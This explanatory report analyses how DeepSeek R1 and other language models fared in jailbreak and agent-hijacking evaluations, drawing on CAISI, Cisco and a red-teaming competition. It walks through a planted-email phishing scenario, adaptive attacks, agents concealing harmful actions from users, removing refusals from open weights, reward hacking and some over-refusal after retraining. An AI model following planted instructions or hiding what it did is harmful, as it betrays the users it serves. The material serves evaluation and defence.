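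Picking the best of 30 jailbreaks also introduces error when there are only 30 requests. Suppose every jailbreak works 10% of the time on some model, and all the results are independent. Each would succeed on three requests on average, but there is about a 54% chance that at least one would succeed on seven or more, making the reported rate 23% or higher. CAISI avoided this problem in its hijacking test by choosing each attack on one set of scenarios and measuring it on another. Its description of the jailbreak test doesn't mention such a step. The error could affect every model, so it matters more for the exact percentages than for large gaps between models.

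The change in scoring is probably the more important one. Language models graded whether each response complied fully, and CAISI also measured what share of relevant keywords it contained, using a separate list for each request. CAISI did this because a jailbroken model may agree to help but then give a useless answer. Indeed, the best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers to cyber requests less detailed.

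NIST's 2025 summary does not rule out the same effect in R1-0528. Ticong described DeepSeek's outputs as detailed, but the 94% figure is only a count of responses. Keyword scoring can't rule it out either, because an answer can contain all the right terms and still be wrong. CAISI acknowledged that its biology benchmark measured compliance and detail but not accuracy.

CAISI was also much more explicit about hosting. It tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through APIs as the public gets them, including any filters for particular subjects. It downloaded the Chinese models' weights and added no filters, to match what someone hosting them would have. It warned that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own APIs, or through other hosts, might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations".

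Someone who has the weights of an open-weight model such as R1 or gpt-oss can remove its refusals altogether, a process known as abliteration, and then has no need for a jailbreak. CAISI therefore described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model. Jailbreak resistance still matters when a company builds a product on the weights, because the product's users can only type prompts.

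The 2026 comparison was weaker in one respect. The US models that CAISI named in its jailbreak setup were all closed and had their filters on, while the Chinese models were all open and had no filters. Without an open US model like gpt-oss in the test, nobody can separate the effect of a developer's safety training from the effect of the filters.

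## The US government's agent hijacking test

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, the source of the 94% jailbreak figure, also tested how easily an outsider could take over an AI agent. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email or a command line. NIST reported that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the data they read. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login credentials.

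### How hijacking differs from jailbreaking

Agent hijacking differs from jailbreaking in that the user is the victim rather than the attacker. The attacker plants instructions in an email, file or web page for the user's agent to read. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from January 2025, the attack exploits a lack of separation between instructions and data. Developers generally have to combine their own trusted instructions with outside data in a single input, and the model can mistake text in the data for a command.

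Training a model to refuse harmful requests is only a partial defence against hijacking, because many hijackings involve actions that a user might legitimately ask for. A user could reasonably tell an assistant to forward a login code, for example. The action is harmful only when the instruction comes from somebody else, so the model has to track where each instruction came from.

Open weights also matter less for hijacking than for jailbreaks. If a company runs an R1 agent on its own email, the attacker can't alter the company's copy of the model, so resistance to hijacking is about as valuable in an open-weight model as in a closed one. DeepSeek's keyword filter might not help much, since the user's message is harmless in a hijacking.

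### One scenario from start to finish

CAISI ran its January 2025 tests on AgentDojo, a public environment for testing AI agents, developed by researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel, the messaging app Slack and banking) and gives the agent tools for each. CAISI fixed some bugs and added three kinds of malicious task: running a program from an untrusted web address, sending out the user's data in bulk, and phishing.

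A scenario with the phishing task could run like this:

1. The user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising the day's emails.
2. The agent uses its email tool to fetch the messages. The attacker wrote one of them, and it contains instructions to email everyone the user is meeting, address each person by name and include a link to some meeting notes. The attacker could control the page behind the link.
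3. The agent either carries on with the summary or looks up the meetings and sends the emails.
4. If the agent completes the attacker's task, the scenario counts as a successful hijacking.

The attack success rate is the share of scenarios that end in a hijacking. AgentDojo normally makes one attempt at each.

CAISI reported an average success rate of 57% across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Some tasks succeeded much more often than the average and others much less. Getting the agent to run a malicious script was among the easier tasks and is also one of the most dangerous, because the attacker's program can then launch other attacks on the user's computer.

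When CAISI made 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of working, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded (1 − 0.43^25 ≈ 1). The 80% average implies that all 25 attempts failed in about a fifth of the scenarios, so some scenarios must have been much harder to hijack than others.

### The rates behind the twelvefold figure

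The malicious tasks in the September 2025 evaluation closely match those CAISI had added to AgentDojo, so the test probably extended that work. NIST's summary doesn't name the test environment or give a rate for any task. Two press accounts do give rates, one by Ticong and the other in Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

| Planted task | DeepSeek model | US comparison | Ratio | Reported by |
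| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steal login codes | "DeepSeek R1": 37% | "U.S. models": 4% | About 9 | Ticong |
| Send phishing emails | V3.1: 48% | Leading US model: 0% | Undefined | Daily Security Review |
| Deliver or run malware | V3.1: "far higher" | No figure | Unknown | Daily Security Review |
| Average over tasks | R1-0528: no figure | US frontier models: no figure | 12 | NIST |

These figures can't be combined into one comparison. Ticong's "DeepSeek R1" could mean the original model or R1-0528, and the phishing figure is for V3.1. The US comparison also changes from a group of models to the leading one, which could make the phishing gap look larger. MeriTalk, a news site, applied the twelvefold figure to DeepSeek's newest model, while NIST reported it for R1-0528.

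NIST ranked R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model. If it also resisted hijacking best, its rate can't be inferred from those of the original R1 or V3.1. The two press figures suggest that some DeepSeek models failed in roughly a third to a half of the scenarios for certain tasks. Neither article gives the number of scenarios.

The twelvefold figure does put a limit on the US rate. R1-0528 can't have followed the planted instructions more than 100% of the time, so the US average was at most 100/12, or about 8%. It could also have been far lower, and the ratio alone doesn't distinguish a model that often fails from one that seldom does. A comparison of 48% with 4% is twelvefold, and so is 12% with 1%:

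| | 48% against 4% | 12% against 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio on one attempt | 12 | 12 |
| Extra hijackings per 100 attacks | 44 | 11 |
| Chance of at least one success in 25 attempts | ~100% against 64% | 96% against 22% |
| Ratio after 25 attempts | 1.6 | 4.3 |

The last two rows assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which CAISI's experiment with repeated attempts shows is too simple. But they illustrate why a large ratio between the models' failure rates on one attempt may matter much less to a company whose agent reads thousands of outside emails. At a 4% failure rate per attempt, even the better model is likely to fail at some point.

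As with Enkrypt AI's multiples, a few results could shift the ratio a lot. In a test of 100 scenarios, one more hijacking of the US model would reduce the ratio from 12 to 9.6 in the first column and to 6 in the second.

The twelvefold comparison included only two US models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and left out the open-weight gpt-oss. Filters may have stopped some of the attacks on those two models. According to MeriTalk, the full report contains a warning that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", which NIST's summary omits.

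### Why fixed attacks can flatter a model

A fixed attack uses the same planted text on every model, while a tester develops or adjusts an adaptive attack for a particular target. CAISI's January 2025 experiment shows how much the choice between them can affect results.

The test targeted Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks against this model, using a random subset of the user tasks in the workspace setting. On the remaining workspace tasks, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the agent's surroundings.

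The 81% is higher than either press figure for DeepSeek, although the attacks and tasks may have been quite different. The 11% reflected attacks that were already known when Anthropic released Claude, and Anthropic hadn't made the model worse between the two measurements.

NIST's summary doesn't explain whether CAISI adapted the September attacks to each model. If CAISI used fixed attacks, the low US rate may partly reflect the US models' training against familiar attacks, and adaptive attacks could have reduced the ratio a lot. As an extreme illustration, if adaptive attacks had raised the US rate to 81%, no model could have been more than 1.23 times as easy to hijack. However, GPT-5 and Opus 4 were newer than the Claude model in the January test and may have been harder to attack.

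Tailored attacks have since succeeded against US products too. OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had bypassed ChatGPT Agent's protections by combining two software vulnerabilities with a hijacking attack.

By July 2026, CAISI was testing models with both public attacks and new ones found by an automated search. For each model, it chose the best of 31 public attacks for each combination of malicious task and route (email, calendar event or document). It ran the automated search on each model too, but for only one task and one route. The two methods can give quite different impressions of a model. No public attack succeeded against GLM-5.2, but it withstood fewer rounds of the automated search than the closed US models did.

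### A public competition to hijack agents

The broadest evidence on adaptive attacks comes from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants to hijack 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

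The competition included V3.1 but not R1. V3.1 can't process images, so it couldn't run the eight scenarios that involved looking at a screen. Participants hijacked it in all 29 of the others. They hijacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the full 37.

The competition rates look low beside 37% or 48% because participants experimented freely and every failed experiment counted as an attempt. In most scenarios, an attack also succeeded only if the agent hid what it had done. In one, an attacker's email told the agent to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final reply concealed it.

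Such choices can change the ratio between the same two models several times over:

| What counts as a success | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An attempt that met all the criteria | 8.5% | 0.5% | 17 |
| An attempt that triggered the harmful action, hidden or not | About 16% | About 2% | About 8 |
| A scenario with at least one successful attempt | 100% | 35% | 2.8 |

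The 2% is an estimate. Dziemian and colleagues report that about 24% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions also passed the concealment check, and 0.5% divided by 0.24 is about 2%. Some of the model's apparent resistance therefore came from telling the user what had happened, which is useful but may come too late.

The competition supports CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Attacks succeeded notably less often against the Claude and GPT models than against the others. The organisers had asked companies to switch off any separate filters, so filters can't explain much of that gap, though they may have widened the gap in CAISI's own test.

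But the competition gives less support to a general contrast between US and Chinese models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than V3.1 overall, and would still have ranked as the most vulnerable model if the screen-based scenarios were excluded. CAISI's September comparison included no Google model. The organisers turned off V3.1's reasoning, so its result is only indirect evidence about R1, a reasoning model. A set of attacks that had worked in the competition succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

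That set of attacks also showed that a fixed test can favour the stronger models, depending on which attacks it includes. Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded on one model against all the others. Those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5, but succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, at rates of 44% to 81%. A tester will therefore find a much larger gap between models when using attacks that beat weak models than when using attacks that beat the strongest one.

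The competition involved commercial interests. Anthropic proposed it, several AI companies sponsored it, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the paper's co-authors. CAISI staff also contributed. But participants saw the models under random false names, which made it hard to go easy on a particular company's model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* repeated that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable than leading US ones, but left out the twelvefold figure.

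### Safety training, agent training and plain incompetence

Weak safety training and weak agent training probably both contributed to DeepSeek's high hijacking rates. Weak safety training would make its models less likely to refuse to send phishing emails or run malware, and weak agent training would lead them to treat text in an email as if the user had written it. The jailbreak tests show that R1's refusals were easy to bypass, but stronger refusals would do little to prevent the theft of login codes if forwarding a code looks like a routine request.

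Planting harmless instructions alongside malicious ones would help separate the two causes. If an agent often follows the harmless instructions but rarely the malicious ones, it recognises harm but can't tell whose instructions it is following. If it follows both equally often, neither defence is working. CAISI's January 2025 set included a harmless email that would serve this purpose, but NIST's summary of the September test includes no such comparison.

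General ability seems to matter less than training in resisting hijacking. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between resistance and scores on a difficult science test, and with 13 models it could easily have been chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded 8.5% of the time and attacks on Kimi 4.8%. Even specialised training doesn't guarantee resistance, since participants also hijacked SecAlign, a Meta model trained to resist planted instructions.

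Low ability can, however, make an agent look safer than it is. To complete the attacker's task, an agent has to find the planted text, decide to follow it and then carry it out:

hijacking rate = P(reads it) × P(follows it, if read) × P(succeeds, if followed)

In a hypothetical example, a capable agent reads the planted text 95% of the time, follows it in 10% of those cases and succeeds in 95% of its attempts. A less capable agent reads the text 60% of the time, follows it in 30% of those cases and succeeds in half of its attempts. Both have a hijacking rate of about 9%, but the less capable agent is three times as likely to follow the planted text once it has read it. Its rate could rise sharply if the developer improved only its use of tools.

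An agent that does nothing would get a perfect security score but be useless. A tester can catch this by also scoring whether the agent finished the user's task. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agent security, treats finishing the user's work and resisting the attack as the two goals of a hijacking test. CAISI's 2026 test also records whether an agent partly completed the malicious task, which catches some agents that tried to follow the attacker's instructions and failed.

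NIST's summary doesn't report how often the agents in the September test finished their ordinary tasks, but the best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every capability benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks. Weaker capability is a poor explanation for the twelvefold gap, because it would tend to lower the rate at which DeepSeek's agents carried out planted instructions. If they sometimes tried to follow one and failed, the true gap in attempts was larger than the gap the test measured.

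## Why R1 was easy to jailbreak

Most jailbreaks worked on the R1 model itself in DeepSeek's own test and in several outside ones, but those tests were not designed to find out why. The usual explanations are DeepSeek's training methods, a lack of safety training, R1's open weights and its Chinese origin. Comparisons with V3, retrained copies of R1 and later Chinese models provide a rough check on each explanation.

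### Cheap training and reinforcement learning

In its January 2025 post, Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The methods it named were reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good outputs), chain-of-thought self-evaluation (having the model check its own reasoning) and distillation. Cisco couldn't test this because it didn't have a similar model trained without those methods. Its five comparison models came from other companies and differed from R1 in their data, their safety training and, in some cases, their filters. One commenter on the post asked how confident Cisco was, and thought it more accurate to say that DeepSeek had put little or no emphasis on safety.

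DeepSeek distilled six smaller models from R1, so distillation can't have weakened the full R1. It may have affected the smaller models, for which DeepSeek skipped the round of reinforcement learning that had rewarded R1 for harmless answers.

R1's low cost is also a poor explanation. Cisco repeated a report that R1 had cost about $6 million to train. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, puts the cost of turning V3-Base into R1 at $294,000 of rented computing time, including the training of R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor. If the $6 million figure is right, nearly all of it went into V3-Base. V3 was built from the same base and resisted jailbreaks much better.

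V3 is the closest thing to a control for the rest of Cisco's claim. People often describe R1 as built on V3, but the two are more like siblings. DeepSeek made V3 by giving V3-Base ordinary chat training, and made R1 by giving V3-Base a long course of reasoning training along with some of V3's chat data. This table gives the share of unsafe answers from each model without DeepSeek's filter:

| Test | V3 | R1 | Gap in points |
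| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's own questions, direct | 17.6% | 25.2% | 7.6 |
| The same questions with jailbreak templates | 36.4% | 85.9% | 49.5 |
| HarmBench, run by DeepSeek, R1's reasoning shown | 33.0% | 65.0% | 32.0 |
| HarmBench, run by DeepSeek, R1's reasoning hidden | 33.0% | 42.0% | 9.0 |
| HarmBench, run by Marjanović and colleagues, direct | 18.0% | 30.0% | 12.0 |
| The same requests with jailbreaks written by R1 | 66.0% | 72.5% | 6.5 |

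R1 did worse in every row, although the gap in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. The two models have the same developer, base model and size, and both have open weights, so the difference must come from what DeepSeek did to V3-Base to produce each model, or from the form of R1's output.

The comparison also suggests that reinforcement learning in general doesn't explain R1's weakness, because DeepSeek used it on V3 as well. R1 differed from V3 in the amount of training aimed at reasoning. Of the roughly 800,000 examples in R1's main fine-tuning stage, about 600,000 were reasoning problems, and most of its reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in mathematics, coding and logic.

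But the comparison can't show that reasoning training caused the weakness, because the safety training may have changed at the same time. DeepSeek reused only portions of V3's fine-tuning data for R1, and it doesn't say how many examples of refusals those portions included.

R1's visible reasoning also widens the gap with V3, which doesn't produce any. Hiding the reasoning cut the HarmBench difference from 32 points to 9. If the judge in DeepSeek's jailbreak test read the reasoning too, the 49.5-point gap could overstate how much more often R1's final answers were unsafe.

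In the test by Marjanović and colleagues, R1 gave harmful answers to 60 of 200 direct requests and V3 to 36. Half of that difference came from 28 requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where R1 gave 13 harmful answers and V3 gave one. On the other 172 requests, R1 gave 47 and V3 gave 35, a difference that could be due to chance. A general loss of refusals would probably have increased harmful answers more evenly across topics. One guess is that R1's heavy training on technical problems made it more likely to treat a question about a toxin as a chemistry exercise.

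The size of the gap differed between the two jailbreak tests, probably because the attacks were so different. Marjanović and colleagues had R1 rewrite each request to look innocent, for example as research for a novel. These rewrites worked so well on every model that they left little room for differences. DeepSeek's templates were easier to resist. V3 rejected only 8.9% of the jailbroken questions but gave safe answers to about 55%, compared with about 12% for R1.

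Evidence from other reasoning models only partly supports Cisco's suspicion. *SafeChain*, a study of 13 reasoning models, found that their safety had not kept up with their reasoning ability, so the problem went beyond R1. But reasoning training doesn't have to leave a model as weak as R1. The reasoning models o1 and gpt-oss held up far better than R1 and R1-0528 in DeepSeek's and CAISI's tests.

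Cisco's word "compromised" also implies that R1 started with safeguards. V3-Base, the model R1 was built on, probably had very few, because DeepSeek trained it on plain web pages and e-books. The word fits the distilled Llama models better, since Meta had already trained the originals to refuse harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues found one of the distilled models less safe than the Llama model it came from. DeepSeek had used no reinforcement learning on it, so fine-tuning on R1's examples was enough to make it less safe.

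### How much safety training DeepSeek did

Marjanović and colleagues called R1's harmful answers unsurprising because the model "has not undergone extensive safety training". DeepSeek's paper shows that R1 had some safety training and gives enough detail to estimate roughly how much.

DeepSeek trained a safety reward model, which scores how safe an answer is, on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It then used that model in R1's final round of reinforcement learning, with 12,000 questions about harmful subjects and 66,000 for training helpfulness. The round lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek included the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400, because it had found that longer training on such rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model's scores rise without its answers getting better.

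Each step in the previous round used 32 questions. If DeepSeek kept that number and drew the helpfulness and safety questions in proportion, R1 practised on at most about 2,000 safety questions:

400 steps × 32 questions = 12,800 questions

12,800 × 12,000 / (66,000 + 12,000) ≈ 1,970

Those steps probably also included mathematics and coding, which would make the true number lower. R1 produced several answers to each question, so the number understates its practice. Its fine-tuning data may also have included refusals. Still, this round probably didn't use most of the 12,000 safety questions.

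Training on the helpfulness questions may also have made R1 easier to jailbreak, though nobody has tested this. The questions included role-playing, which many jailbreaks rely on, and DeepSeek scored each answer for either helpfulness or safety, never both. R1 could therefore earn a reward for playing a role well, with no penalty if the answer was harmful.

DeepSeek doesn't say whether any of its safety questions contained jailbreaks. If few did, that would help explain why R1 handled direct questions so much better than jailbroken ones.

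The comparison with V3 is a good reason to doubt that a lack of safety training is the whole explanation. DeepSeek wrote that it built on V3's training process and used a similar mix of preference data and prompts for R1's reward models. If V3 had much the same safety training and still resisted far more jailbreaks, something else about R1 must matter too. But DeepSeek hasn't published the amounts for V3, so it's hard to know how similar the training was.

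### Retrained versions of R1

Several teams have given R1 or its distilled models more safety training. If a modest amount makes a model much more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its reasoning, strong reasoning and jailbreak resistance are compatible, and DeepSeek could probably have done more. That result wouldn't prove that a lack of safety training caused R1's weakness, since extra safety training would help most models.

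*RealSafe-R1* (2025) has the clearest jailbreak results, though only for distilled models. The researchers gave R1 explicit instructions on when to refuse, had it write 15,000 examples of reasoning about safety, and fine-tuned the distilled models on those examples. In their own tests, the 32-billion-parameter model's average harm score fell from 0.73 to 0.27 under one jailbreak method and from 0.61 to 0.10 under another. They reported that the models could still reason well.

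R1 could evidently write a suitable refusal when told to, so an inability to recognise harmful requests wasn't the problem. The safety training set was about 2% of the size of the one DeepSeek had used to make the distilled models, so more training of this kind would have added very little to DeepSeek's costs. This is another reason to doubt that R1 was easy to jailbreak because it was cheap to develop.

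Some of the improvement may come from refusing too much. One example of a "harmful" query in *RealSafe-R1* is about ways of executing a person. The original model listed past and present methods of execution, as an encyclopaedia would, and the retrained model refused to answer. A judge that counts the first answer as a failure will give a model a better score for becoming less useful.

Microsoft retrained the full R1 and released the result as MAI-DS-R1, which GitHub added to its model platform on 17 April (GitHub, 2025). Microsoft's model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, describes 110,000 training examples about safety and refusals from a public dataset, and about 350,000 more, in several languages, on topics where people had reported biased answers. As with RealSafe-R1, the original R1 wrote the reasoning and the answers, according to Microsoft.

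Microsoft tested the model on 320 HarmBench requests and reported that it produced less harmful content than both R1 and R1-1776, a version retrained by the US company Perplexity. The model's general reasoning stayed about as good as R1's. Microsoft called its measure an attack success rate, but the model card doesn't mention any jailbreaks, so the requests may all have been direct. If so, the result shows better refusals but is little evidence of jailbreak resistance. Microsoft warns in the card that the model may still be vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

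In September 2025, the Chinese technology company Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which it had developed with Zhejiang University. (An unrelated retrained R1 has the same name. It comes from *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), a paper from that March.) Huawei's own tests produced these figures, which are rates of successful defence, so higher is better:

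| What Huawei measured | Result for R1-Safe |
| --- | --- |
| Common harmful content | Nearly 100% |
| Harmful requests disguised by role-play, invented scenarios or coded text | 40% |
| Overall | 83% |
| Overall lead over the original R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 8% to 15% |
| Loss of general performance compared with R1 | Under 1% |

The first three come from The Standard's *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*, and the last two from Tech Edition (2025).

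Sixty percent of the disguised requests still got through. This result matters most here, but the overall figure hides it. If the test contained only those two kinds of request, a score of 83% means that about 28% of them were disguised, and a different mix would have given a different score. The 60% is also hard to interpret without the original R1's result on the same requests. In DeepSeek's test, about 86% of R1's answers to jailbroken questions were unsafe, so 60% may be a real improvement, but the two tests used different questions and attacks.

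Huawei and Microsoft also had partly opposite goals. Huawei counted politically sensitive content as harmful, along with toxic speech and incitement to crime, while Microsoft trained its version to answer questions on political topics that R1 had blocked. Part of Huawei's near-perfect score therefore reflects more effective censorship of political content, which a US tester would probably count as a fault.

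Each of these results comes from the team that retrained the model. All of them indicate that extra training can improve R1's refusals with little harm to its reasoning. The evidence that it can also make R1 resist jailbreaks is weaker, because the best evidence comes from distilled models and Huawei's version still failed most of the time.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change how the model responds to a prompt. If DeepSeek had kept R1's weights secret and served the model without a filter, the same jailbreaks would have worked just as well.

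Attackers can exploit access to a model's weights, but neither Cisco nor the testers who pasted in old jailbreaks used that access to attack R1. A developer also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, which could explain why an old jailbreak keeps working, but not why R1 was vulnerable in its first week.

The missing filter probably accounts for some of the gap between R1's weights and closed US models, but it can't explain why R1 did so much worse than the open models V3 and Qwen2.5 in DeepSeek's jailbreak tests. Another open model, Llama-3.1-405B, did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test, where 96% of attacks on it succeeded. Open models therefore vary a lot in how easily they can be jailbroken, and their ranking depends on the attack.

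Cisco argued in May 2026 that closed frontier models are also vulnerable to repeated jailbreak attempts, and that single-prompt and multi-turn tests rank them differently.

### Chinese origin

Qwen2.5 and V3 are also the best evidence that R1's Chinese origin doesn't explain why it was easy to jailbreak. Chinese companies had released both models before R1, and both resisted DeepSeek's templates much better.

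A later example is Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026. CAISI tested its weights without a filter, so any resistance came from the model itself. GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack and refused most of the malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective public jailbreak.

GLM-5.2 did worse in other tests. It never refused on ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software over many steps. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards didn't fully prevent it from helping with hacking when the request wasn't openly malicious. With or without a jailbreak, GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. The difference from the US models on biology may be due to their filters as much as their training.

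These results show that a Chinese open-weight model can resist common attacks, but not that Chinese models are as resistant as US ones on average. A model from June 2026 is also weak evidence of what DeepSeek could have done 17 months earlier. In its summary, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to both hijacking and jailbreaks than two other models it tested, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. All three are Chinese and open, so the differences between them must come from something else, most likely their training.

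DeepSeek's refusals had improved by V4-Pro, but the model was still easy to jailbreak. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, from May 2026, it refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, but three kinds of jailbreak succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. None took much skill, and the slowest took an attacker about two and a half hours to prepare. The fastest took 15 minutes because somebody had already published it for an earlier DeepSeek model, V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

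DeepSeek had evidently trained V4-Pro to refuse, and the training worked on plain requests. The amount of safety training therefore doesn't fully explain why DeepSeek's models are easy to jailbreak. It also matters whether a developer trains against jailbreaks, including those already circulating online. FAR.AI didn't run the same attacks on GLM-5.2, so nobody knows whether that model would have resisted them any better.

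DeepSeek's national origin may still have influenced which refusals it cared about. Microsoft compiled 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 had blocked, and had to retrain the weights to get answers, so DeepSeek had managed to make R1 avoid some subjects. Chinese rules on political content could explain that choice, but they gave the company no reason to neglect jailbreaks for weapons or malware, which DeepSeek's own filter rules also forbid.

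### Safety training or reasoning training

Two possible explanations remain for R1 itself. It may have had too little safety training, especially against jailbreaks, and its heavy training on reasoning may have made it more vulnerable. The first explanation has somewhat better support. DeepSeek's paper describes a short period of safety training late in the process, and retraining improved the models' refusals without much loss of reasoning. But V3 apparently had similar safety training and did far better under DeepSeek's jailbreaks, which is hard to explain unless R1's reasoning training or its visible reasoning also contributed.

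The two explanations are compatible. DeepSeek may have given R1 roughly the safety training that had been adequate for an ordinary chat model, and that may not have been enough for a model with so much reasoning training. This narrower version of Cisco's claim leaves out cost and distillation, and it doesn't assume that reinforcement learning is harmful in itself. It fits the evidence fairly well.

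DeepSeek could probably settle much of the question by running the same jailbreaks on each version of the model it has already trained, which would show when the weakness appeared. Its paper compares R1-Zero, three intermediate versions and the finished R1 on 21 tests of ability, but reports no safety results for the earlier versions. If the last intermediate version resisted jailbreaks better than the finished R1, the likely cause would be the final round of training, a large share of which was for helpfulness. If that version was just as weak, the final round failed to fix an existing problem.

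## How the press, companies and governments used the results

Journalists reported Cisco's 100% attack success rate within days, and by March 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had cited R1's weak refusals in policy submissions to the White House. Members of Congress mostly criticized DeepSeek on other grounds until that September, when CAISI published jailbreak results alongside findings on censorship, cost and the spread of Chinese models.

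### Press coverage in February 2025

Two days after Cisco's post, Dyos reported in *Fortune* that the researchers had tried "50 common 'jailbreak' prompts" on R1 and that it had failed every test. The 50 were harmful tasks from HarmBench, and a program wrote up to 240 new prompts for each. "Common" suggests prompts that anyone could copy from a website. Other testers did find that such prompts worked on R1, but Cisco didn't report trying them. Fifty successes from 50 prompts would also mean that R1 never refused, which the test didn't show. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* described "50 separate attacks", which gave the same wrong impression of the number of tries.

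The mistake was easy to make because Cisco called the HarmBench tasks "prompts" and did not report the number of tries. SecurityWeek described the method more accurately, explaining that Cisco had run an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on the 50 prompts.

The attack used on R1 also worked on 96% of the tasks against Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and 86% against OpenAI's GPT-4o, as some readers of Cisco's post pointed out in the comments. The *Fortune* story compared R1 only with OpenAI's o1-preview, at 26%, so its readers could easily have concluded that R1 was about four times as easy to jailbreak as its US rivals.

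Gizmodo, Futurism and TechRadar did report Llama's score, but their headlines mentioned only DeepSeek. Futurism's *DeepSeek Failed Every Security Test* noted that Llama had "flunked almost as badly". TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* attributed the 86% score to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a nonexistent model whose name seems to combine GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 64%. Gizmodo called R1 the least secure mainstream model to have faced this kind of test, a ranking that depended on the two tasks out of 50 on which the attacks on Llama failed.

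All five outlets put OpenAI's model at about 26%. The researchers' paper gives 56%, but it came out a few days after Cisco's post, when the lower figure was already circulating.

Dyos and Gizmodo wrote about DeepSeek's "chatbot", which most readers would take to mean the app, but Cisco had tested the R1 model and didn't mention the app's filter. One commenter on Cisco's post told another reader not to confuse the model with the service. Another noted that Nvidia and Amazon had started offering R1 to their customers, and wondered why neither company had mentioned risks on this scale. US companies had commercial interests on both sides, since some were selling access to R1 while others were competing with it or selling protection against it.

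Some of the coverage also mixed jailbreaks with politics. Dyos added that R1 would discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests if a user asked it to write with special characters, and presented this as a further lapse. Getting round political censorship is quite different from getting help with a crime, even if the same kind of trick works for both. Gizmodo was more careful. It thought some complaints about censorship were easy point-scoring, but that it was fair to criticise DeepSeek for building safeguards against awkward political questions and not against harmful ones. That criticism is still slightly too strong, because DeepSeek had trained R1 to refuse harmful requests, though the training worked much better on plain requests than on jailbreaks.

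*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), blamed R1's weak protections on the Chinese Communist Party's "desire for speed and influence". Jailbreak tests cannot show why a model's protections are weak, and this explanation fits poorly with DeepSeek's own results, in which two other Chinese models, V3 and Qwen2.5, resisted jailbreaks far better than R1.

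### What Anthropic and OpenAI told the White House

In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Anthropic and OpenAI both cited R1 in their replies, but in quite different ways.

Anthropic (2025) wrote on 6 March that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when they were clearly malicious. It did not say how many questions it asked, describe its method or give results for other models. The questions seem to have been direct requests, so the result was evidence of weak refusals rather than a successful jailbreak. It is broadly consistent with the high rate of harmful answers that Marjanović and colleagues got from plain requests on similar topics.

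Anthropic told the White House that R1 lacked capabilities of direct concern for national security. In the same section, it warned that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet was getting better at tasks relevant to biological weapons. It used R1 to argue that the government should be able to test any powerful model quickly, whether foreign or American, and asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that later became CAISI.

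Anthropic's submission also called for tighter controls on chip exports, which would slow its Chinese competitors. Anthropic didn't cite R1's answers in that section, but it had a commercial interest in how officials saw Chinese AI.

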